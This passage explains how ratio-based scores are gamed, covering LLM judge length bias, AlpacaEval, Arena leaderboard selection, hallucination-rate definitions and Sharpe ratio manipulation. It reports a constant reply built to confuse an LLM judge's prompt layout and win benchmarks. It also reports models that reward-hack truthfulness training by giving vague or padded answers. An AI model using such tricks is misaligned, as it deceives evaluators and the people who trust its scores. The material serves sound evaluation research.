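| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

The correction shrank the gap between concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly eliminated it for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4, the gap fell only from 14 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report that the variation fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to the size of the scores, most of which the correction raised. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

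The correction created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut each of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. In the altered data, short answers lost and full-length answers won, so the regression predicted that the model would win often if all its answers were full length. The altered answers' win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

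They also tried dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference. This resisted truncation better, but it was more sensitive to requests for detail, and its correlation with Chatbot Arena was slightly lower, at 0.96.

Any correction for length assumes that length should not count. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in an answer, which does. Its experiments suggest that judges prefer longer answers because they contain more information. If users want that information, a length correction removes credit for some of an answer's quality as well as for its padding.

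### A constant reply at the top of the leaderboard

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested AlpacaEval with "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction. Replies that used simple persuasion, such as self-praise or telling the judge which answer to choose, won less than 1% of comparisons.

A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did much better, because it confused the judge about which text was the question and which were the answers. Zheng and colleagues then added a string of characters to the start of the reply. They found the string by trying random changes and keeping those that worked best on a separate, public set of instructions. They never used AlpacaEval's own instructions to design the reply.

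| AlpacaEval result in 2024 | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Constant reply, layout only | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Constant reply with added string | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The length correction could not correct for this because it changes only the length term. The reply won whatever the instruction was, and length did not explain its wins, so the regression counted them as model quality. Because the reply was short and the judge usually favoured long answers, the correction raised its score by almost ten points, which made the score a worse measure of quality.

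A different control, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, would have exposed this trick. A benchmark could show the judge each model's answers next to the wrong instructions. A model that answers the instructions it was given should then lose almost every comparison, while a model that always gives the same reply would keep its win rate.

The experiment shows that adjusting for one known confounder leaves the others exploitable, including any that a cheat invents later. It doesn't show that the adjustment was a mistake, because without it the constant reply would still have won 76.9% of comparisons, and the ranking of models that tried to answer would have agreed less well with human votes. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* also supports adjustment, with evidence from reward models, which score answers one at a time. Removing an estimate of length bias improved the performance of 33 such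 models by an average of 3.11 points on a standard test.

### More corrections, and different judges

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids depending on a single opponent by fitting one score to each model from votes on many different pairs. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one model beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.

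In August 2024 Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which adds terms to the regression for an answer's length, headers, bold text and lists (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). Length had the largest effect. With the new terms, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that the votes are observational and that other confounders may remain. For example, working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

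The list of adjustments has kept growing. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a 2025 version that also accounts for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two more biases in votes from comparisons that began partway through a conversation. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. For its search leaderboard, however, it had gone back to the plain regression in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

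Automated judges have also changed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. A bias score of 0 means the judge showed no preference, and 1 means it always chose the answer with the feature being tested.

| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
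| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting was the largest bias for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, for which length mattered slightly more. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers. Answer order, a serious problem with earlier judges, had almost no effect. In a check with 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

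Soumik reduced the errors by having the judge score each answer on five criteria, explain its reasoning and then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still disagreed with many of the votes, although people also disagree with one another.

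In 2026 Arena introduced its own judge, a reward model trained on millions of human votes. It predicts such votes 8–10% more accurately than the general-purpose models Arena compared it with. For models released after its training data ended, its rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with rankings from live votes. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a similar correlation with human rankings when the null model beat it. These correlations were measured on ordinary submissions, so they don't show how a judge would handle a reply designed to deceive it.

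Agreement with human votes is also a limited goal. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that preference votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and do little to reward factual correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

Some of Arena's newer scores, which measure what an agent does during a task, have had problems with their denominators. Its steerability score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that was right the first time got no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

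### Publishing only the best score

A company can also raise its position by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. To interpret that result, readers need to know how many versions were tested. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the conference abstract of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

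Part of the advantage is luck, since picking the highest of several noisy scores is another case of regressional failure. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

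If luck is the only advantage, a rough calculation favours the smaller figures. The ranges for the identical copies extended about 21 points either way. If these are 95% ranges, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this bias, and a score based only on votes cast after the best copy was chosen would not have it.

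The versions usually differ, however, and a company can choose the one that best suits the voters. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That depends on whether the version voters like most is also the best for other purposes and the one the public gets. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. New votes would not have corrected that score, because people did prefer the customised model's answers.

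Arena's rules are now stricter. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before the full release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies may still test several versions and get the results privately, so readers of the leaderboard cannot see how many scores a company had to choose from.

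## The share of answers that are wrong

People who vote for the better of two answers may not notice that the one they prefer is false. Factual questions with known answers allow a stricter test. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a benchmark of short factual questions in which each response is graded as correct, wrong or not attempted (an abstention, in which the model declines to answer).

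A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is a ratio commonly used to measure a model's reliability, but the model can lower it by answering less.

### Which questions go in the denominator

Accuracy over all questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves abstentions out of the denominator:

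$$\text{accuracy on attempted questions} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}$$

The hallucination rate has at least three definitions, each of which divides the number of wrong answers by a different number. For short questions, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) divides by the total number of questions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of attempts. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, divides by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. The table applies all three definitions to two invented models.

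| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Abstained | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 11% |

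Model B has the higher hallucination rate as a share of attempts, and Model A has the higher rate on the other two definitions.

The same reversal occurs with real models. Robertson and colleagues asked 25 models to describe people, works and other subjects, and first checked whether each response matched its subject at all. GPT-oss-20B failed this check in 49.6% of its attempts and Llama 3.3 70B in 27.1%. But GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, while Llama declined 6%. GPT-oss-20B therefore failed on 21.8% of all questions and Llama on 25.4%, so GPT-oss-20B does better by this measure.

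Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model bluffs when it doesn't know the answer, but it can rise when the model learns more. Suppose Model A learns the answers to ten questions it used to decline. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but the denominator falls from 40 to 30, so its rate rises from 50% to 67%.

The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures cannot be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

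### Silence and guessing

A model that declines every question gives no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is zero both as a share of all questions and as a share of questions not answered correctly. As a share of attempted questions, the rate is undefined, but it becomes 0% if the model answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest. Accuracy on attempted questions has the same weakness as the help desk's resolution rate, which was highest when the agent accepted only the ticket most likely to be resolved.

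Giving some credit for abstention can also make a model that rarely answers look good. Robertson and colleagues' overall score awards up to three points for a response and one for an abstention. A model that declined everything would therefore score about 33% before their adjustment for difficulty, which is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models.

Accuracy over all questions has the opposite problem. Its denominator is fixed, so a model cannot raise it by abstaining, but it can raise it by guessing. In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. They show that training a model to imitate text produces some errors even if the text contains none. Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong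 answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and an abstention earns none, so the model maximises its expected score by always answering, like a student in an exam without negative marking.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They would change the scoring of the main benchmarks and state in the instructions the penalty for errors. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions, but notes that in tasks such as writing code, an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

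OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy over all questions would put o4-mini first, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right.

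### The price of a wrong answer

A designer can discourage both guessing and silence by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, an answer earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda.$$

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

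If $\lambda$ is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If $\lambda$ is 3, the threshold is 75%, and if $\lambda$ is zero, any chance of being right is enough. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average when $\lambda$ is 1 and loses 0.6 when $\lambda$ is 3. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a recognition system should refuse to classify something.

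Some designers also give a reward $a$ for abstaining, which may be negative. The threshold is then $(a+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$.

This reward avoids the collapse onto the surest question because it puts a fixed price on attempts. Its total can be written as

$$\text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{wrong} = (1+\lambda)\left(\text{correct} - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} \times \text{attempted}\right).$$

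The expression in brackets has the form $N - \rho D$, but the coefficient $\rho$ stays at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ instead of rising with performance, so a question that was worth attempting is still worth attempting as performance improves.

The main score in Artificial Analysis's benchmark, AA-Omniscience, runs from −100 to 100, with credit for correct answers, a penalty for wrong ones and nothing for refusals. A model scores zero when it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, so $\lambda$ is in effect 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, treats this score as separate from both accuracy and hallucination rate. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and taken fourth place.

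That result follows from the choice of penalty. Model A in the table above scores 40 with $\lambda = 1$ but zero with $\lambda = 3$, the same as a silent model. Someone who can easily check an answer may want a low penalty, while a doctor may want a high one.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

The threshold determines what a model should do if it knows its chance of being right on each question. Several groups have tested whether training produces that behaviour.

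In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point ($\lambda = 1$), and the reward $a$ for "I don't know" varied between runs. The threshold is therefore $(1+a)/2$. The results below are the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

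| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, a blind guess among the four options earns as much on average, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. As the reward rose to 0.3, Granite went from answering every question to answering none. Qwen kept most of its correct answers, and its wrong answers fell by about three quarters.

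Granite's collapse is roughly what would be expected of a model that cannot distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would miss. It was right about 49% of the time, so choosing questions to answer at random was no longer worthwhile once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen was right about 61% of the time, yet with the threshold at 65% it still answered more than half of the questions and got 82% of those right, so it must have had some ability to recognise the questions it would miss. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

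Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended maths questions, where it initially abstained only 0.03% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and Granite's abstention rate stayed at zero. They then trained it on examples of abstaining before applying reinforcement learning. After that, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.95 to 0 increased the abstention rate from 5.4% to 96.1%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27% to 49%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 25.2% to 1.9%.

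### Why models departed from the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Abstaining earned no reward, and the penalty for errors varied between runs. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. If it treated all problems alike, it should switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of $0.701/0.299$, or about 2.34.

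| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the two lowest penalties, the model answered most of the problems on which its chance of being right was below the threshold for answering. It also kept answering at a penalty of 2.9, where its starting accuracy was too low for answering to score better than abstaining on average. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that applied the threshold to each question would have abstained on more problems as the penalty rose, starting with the hardest.

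Their explanation starts with the training method, GRPO, which compares each answer with a group of attempts at the same problem, as Kevin's training did for GPU kernels. A group pushes the model towards answering or abstaining only if some attempts answer and others abstain. But an update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. If this effect spreads evenly, the model becomes either more or less willing to answer all problems, depending on its average success rate on those where it still sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. A problem that the model always solves does not at first counteract a shift towards abstaining, because all eight samples get the same reward, leaving no difference to compare. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spread between examples on their logic and code tasks, but not on the maths problems.

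The average success rate also changes during training, which creates a "race" between the model becoming accurate enough to benefit from answering and ceasing to answer. At a penalty of 2.9, abstaining earned more reward at first, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy on the problems it answered had passed the 75% needed for answering to earn more. It was still answering often enough to benefit, so it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy and reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering, between steps 40 and 80.

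Accuracy on attempted questions could also have risen because the model stopped attempting hard ones. To check this, Bottman and Oblomkov looked at the runs with the lowest penalty, in which the model hardly ever abstained. Accuracy rose to 79% in those runs too, so most of the rise was probably real improvement.

A control experiment on the logic task supports the idea of a race. The model could make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward, or attempt an honest answer that earned a reward only if a checker accepted its supporting evidence. The control runs rewarded honest answers at random, whether or not the evidence was valid, so the model gained nothing by improving. Honest answers earned the same average reward at the start in both kinds of run. In nine pairs of checked and control runs, the unproved claim earned more at first. The model kept giving honest answers in five of those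 checked runs and in none of the control runs. Two other checked runs were undecided. There was no such control for abstention, and the runs at the two middle penalties had only one seed each.

On the same task, the model did better when it trained first with a generous reward for valid honest answers and later with the harsher one. For abstention, this suggests starting with a low penalty for errors and raising it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

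The training method can also override the designer's penalty. Many versions of GRPO measure scores in standard deviations from the group's average, as Kevin's training did. Bottman and Oblomkov left this step out. With it, if seven of eight samples abstain and one answers, a right answer scores 2.6 standard deviations above the average and a wrong one 2.6 below, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The penalty is then effectively 1 and the threshold 50%, a result Bottman and Oblomkov credit to Che and colleagues.

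### When abstention falls on the right questions

Chen and colleagues got a model to abstain more selectively, using a reward that seems as though it should encourage abstention. Their system retrieves web pages about the question, and a second language model checks the response against them. The response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer, and by the threshold rule a model should answer only if it is certain.

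A penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour prevents this. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty makes low-reward responses rarer and keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded ones. Suppose the original model answers a familiar question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 8% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to abstentions, the model will be right 98% of the time. On an obscure question that it originally answers correctly 2% of the time, wrongly 90% of the time and abstains from 8% of the time, it will end up abstaining 80% of the time. The calculation is idealised, because Chen and colleagues' training left many wrong answers in place, but it shows how abstention can concentrate on questions the model would have got wrong.

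They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |

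The last row is calculated from the other figures. On PopQA, the share of correct answers fell by 2.4 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers fell by 44.4. If the model had abstained at random, correct answers would have fallen to about 10%. When the instructions required an answer to every question, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the original on both sets, so it had not lost knowledge.

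With a weaker penalty for drift, the model still gamed the reward by giving overly short, uninformative responses, which have fewer chances to contain an error. If each claim is 90% likely to be true, a response with one claim is entirely correct 90% of the time, but a response with ten independent claims is entirely correct only 35% of the time. Tripling the penalty stopped these short responses.

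Chen and colleagues also tried a ratio reward, which scored a response by the share of its claims that the retrieved pages supported. The model learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace details with safe generalities. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9%. On a biography-writing test, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but barely changed the number of correct ones, from 8.8 to 8.6.

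*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. It estimates difficulty from $\hat{p}$, the share of attempts that are correct in the group of answers GRPO already samples, and gives an abstention a bonus of $1 - 2\hat{p}$. The bonus is +1 if every attempt fails, zero if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

This bonus leaves the threshold at 50%, although Pan and colleagues present it as a replacement for a fixed threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 1, an answer earns $2\hat{p} - 1$ on average, which is below $1 - 2\hat{p}$ exactly when $\hat{p}$ is below 50%. The bonus does strengthen the incentive on questions far from the threshold.

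They add the bonus after GRPO has compared the samples, because including it in the reward would change the comparison. Suppose one sample is correct, three are wrong and four abstain. Under the fixed reward, the correct answer lies 1.89 standard deviations above the average. Here $\hat{p}$ is 25%, so each abstention would get a bonus of 0.5. Including this bonus in the reward would raise the average and put the correct answer only 1.26 standard deviations above it, so the model would learn less from a rare success on a hard question.

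The gains were small. TIAR scored better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, on a measure combining how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how many of its refusals were justified. It was more accurate on 11 of 24 datasets. Each result came from a single training run, so this is weak evidence that the method helps.

A designer can also add abstention without retraining the model. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activations as it works and estimate its chance of finishing with a correct answer. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops and abstains, which also saves computing time. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, accuracy on the rest was 64%,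 compared with 34% for simpler methods. But the number of correct answers per 100 problems fell from 16 to about six, so this may be a good trade only if a person or a stronger model takes over the other 90.

### What to report with the ratio

The simplest remedy for misleading ratios is to publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a fixed set of questions, with partial answers counted separately. Readers can then calculate any of the ratios above or apply their own penalty for errors. If the score includes a penalty, the report should state it and say whether the model was told about it, since a model may guess more if it isn't told that errors are penalised.

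These counts depend on how often a model abstains. Robertson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the right subject in 38.8% of responses, but Llama described the wrong thing in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, mainly because Llama abstained more. To separate knowledge from caution, a tester can also require an answer to every question, as Chen and colleagues did. Davidov and colleagues instead report accuracy on attempted questions across a range of abstention rates, so readers can compare systems at the same rate.

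A model can lower its share of wrong claims in long responses by saying less, so evaluations also need to count correct claims. OpenAI published such a count for GPT-5 in 2025, using real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, while correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, but correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9.

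## Return per unit of risk: a ratio with a theory of manipulation

An investment fund can lower its measured risk by giving up the gains from its best months, much as a language model can lower its share of wrong answers by declining to answer. Economists have calculated how far a fund manager with no skill can raise the usual measure of return per unit of risk, and what properties a score needs to prevent this.

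The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966 to evaluate mutual funds:

$$S = \frac{\bar r - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the fund's average return, $r_f$ is the return on a safe asset such as government bills, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fund's excess return, which is its return minus $r_f$. A fund that earns 8% a year when the safe rate is 3%, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 0.5. The ratio's main advantage over ranking funds by return alone is that borrowing to double every investment doesn't change it, because doing so doubles both the excess return and the standard deviation.

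### Good years that lower the score

The standard deviation counts unusually good results as risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who knew in advance which half of the companies in each American industry would do better in the coming year. From 1981 to 1999, buying those companies and betting against the rest would have returned 64% a year on average and 46% in the worst year. The strategy's Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because its returns varied. If the analyst had thrown away everything above 46% each year, the returns would have been constant and the ratio infinite.

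A higher return in one period raises the ratio, $S$, only if that return is less than $1/S$ standard deviations above the average. For a fund with an annual ratio of 2, a higher return in a year already half a standard deviation above average lowers the ratio. A manager can therefore raise the ratio by selling the best outcomes to someone else.

### Selling options

Options make this easy. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell. Someone who owns shares and sells calls on them collects a fee now and gives up any large gains later. Someone who sells puts collects a fee for insuring the buyer against a fall in the asset's price.

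Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the effect for a share index with an expected return of 15% a year and a standard deviation of about 15%, assuming a safe rate of 5%. None of the positions below requires an ability to predict prices.

| Position, per unit of the index | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.631 |
| Index, with 0.84 calls sold | 0.731 |
| Index, with 0.77 calls and 2.58 puts sold | 0.743 |
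| Best possible combination of options | 0.748 |

The best combination follows from a general formula. Let $p_i$ be the actual probability of outcome $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that market prices imply. The excess return that maximises the ratio is

$$x_i = \bar x + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right), \qquad S_{\max}^2 = \sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i} - 1,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average excess return and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Investors pay extra for protection against crashes, so $q_i$ exceeds $p_i$ in a crash, and the best position loses most there. Its gains have an upper limit, and its losses have a long tail.

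The improvement depends on how often the fund reports. For the same index, the best combination raises the ratio by 19% when each return covers a year, but by only 1.4% when it covers a month.

Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report on a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. The fund appears to have achieved this partly by selling puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million on its investment in the fund.

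### Changing risk midway

A manager can also raise the ratio by changing the fund's risk in response to early results. Suppose a fund's strategy has an average excess return of 9% and a standard deviation of 15%, a ratio of 0.6. Halfway through the period over which investors will judge it, its average excess return is −2%, with the usual standard deviation. If the second half goes as expected, the ratio for the whole period will be about 0.22 at the same level of risk, but about 0.36 if the fund borrows to take five times the risk, because the second half then dominates the average. With more borrowing, the ratio approaches a limit of 0.39.

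After a good start, the best response is milder. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the manager should aim for a future average excess return of

$$\bar x_{\text{future}} = \bar x_{\text{past}}\,\frac{1 + 1/S_{\text{past}}^2}{1 + 1/S_{\max}^2}.$$

If the same fund averaged 14% in the first half and the best ratio it can achieve in the second is 0.6, it should aim for about 8% in the second half, slightly less than its usual 9%. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a manager who protects a lucky gain by moving entirely into safe assets. Here, that would be a mistake even for a manager who cared only about the ratio, which would fall from 0.76 to 0.55. Holding only safe assets in the second half would lower the average return, and the difference between the two halves would itself count as risk.

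Evidence that managers behave this way is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks, who found that mutual funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and a later study by Busse, who disputed that finding using daily data.

### A record too short to contain a crash

Selling options at market prices can raise a fund's true long-run ratio. A bet at fair odds lowers the true ratio but can still raise the measured one.

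Suppose a fund gains 4.5% in half of all months and loses 3.5% in the other half, and the safe rate is zero. Each month its manager, who has no skill, adds a bet that has a 1% chance of losing 30% of the fund and otherwise gains 0.303%. The odds are fair, so the bet doesn't change the average return. The ratios below are annualised in the usual way, by multiplying the monthly ratio by $\sqrt{12}$.

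| | Without the bet | With the bet, no crash yet | With the bet, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 0.50% | 0.80% | 0.50% |
| Standard deviation | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The chance of getting through three years without a crash is $0.99^{36}$, or 70%. If there is no crash, the ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.70, and the danger is not visible in the record of returns. If there is one crash, the average return falls to just below zero. Averaged over all outcomes, and ignoring luck in ordinary months, the measured ratio is about 0.46, so the manager can expect a higher score from a bet that makes the fund worse.

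In Rácz's extreme version, a manager puts the whole fund in safe assets and sells one option that will probably expire worthless within a month. If it does, the fund has a positive excess return with no variation, and its ratio is infinite.

### A score that resists manipulation

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch returned to the problem in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They found that gaming could substantially affect popular measures even when trading was expensive, and worked out what a manipulation-proof measure must look like. As Rácz explains, they set four conditions:

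- The measure gives each fund a single number, so that investors can rank funds.
- The number depends on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund.
- A manager without special information cannot expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark portfolio, but one with such information can.
- The measure is consistent with the standard conditions for equilibrium in financial markets.

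These conditions determine the formula. To prevent a manager from gaining by reacting to past results, the score must be built from a sum in which each period contributes separately. Each contribution must rise with the return, so that throwing money away never helps. It must also rise more and more slowly (in mathematical terms, it must be concave), so that adding risk for no extra return lowers the expected score. Consistency with market equilibrium then requires a power function. If $x_t = (1+r_t)/(1+r_{f,t})$ is the fund's growth relative to the safe asset in period $t$, the contribution is

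$$u(x_t) = \frac{x_t^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}.$$

Economists call such a function a utility function because it describes how much an investor values each result. The number $\rho$ is the investor's risk aversion.

To turn the average utility into a familiar unit, the measure asks what constant annual premium over the safe rate, $\Theta$, would give the same average. If each of $T$ periods lasts $\Delta t$ years, this means solving

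$$\left(e^{\Theta \Delta t}\right)^{1-\rho} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{1-\rho},$$

which gives the published formula:

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{1-\rho}\right).$$

The logarithm and rescaling do not change the ranking of funds, so $\Theta$ ranks them by average utility. Under the Sharpe ratio, the value of another 1% this month depends on the average and standard deviation of all the other months. Under $\Theta$, the best choice for the rest of the period is the same after a good start as after a bad one.

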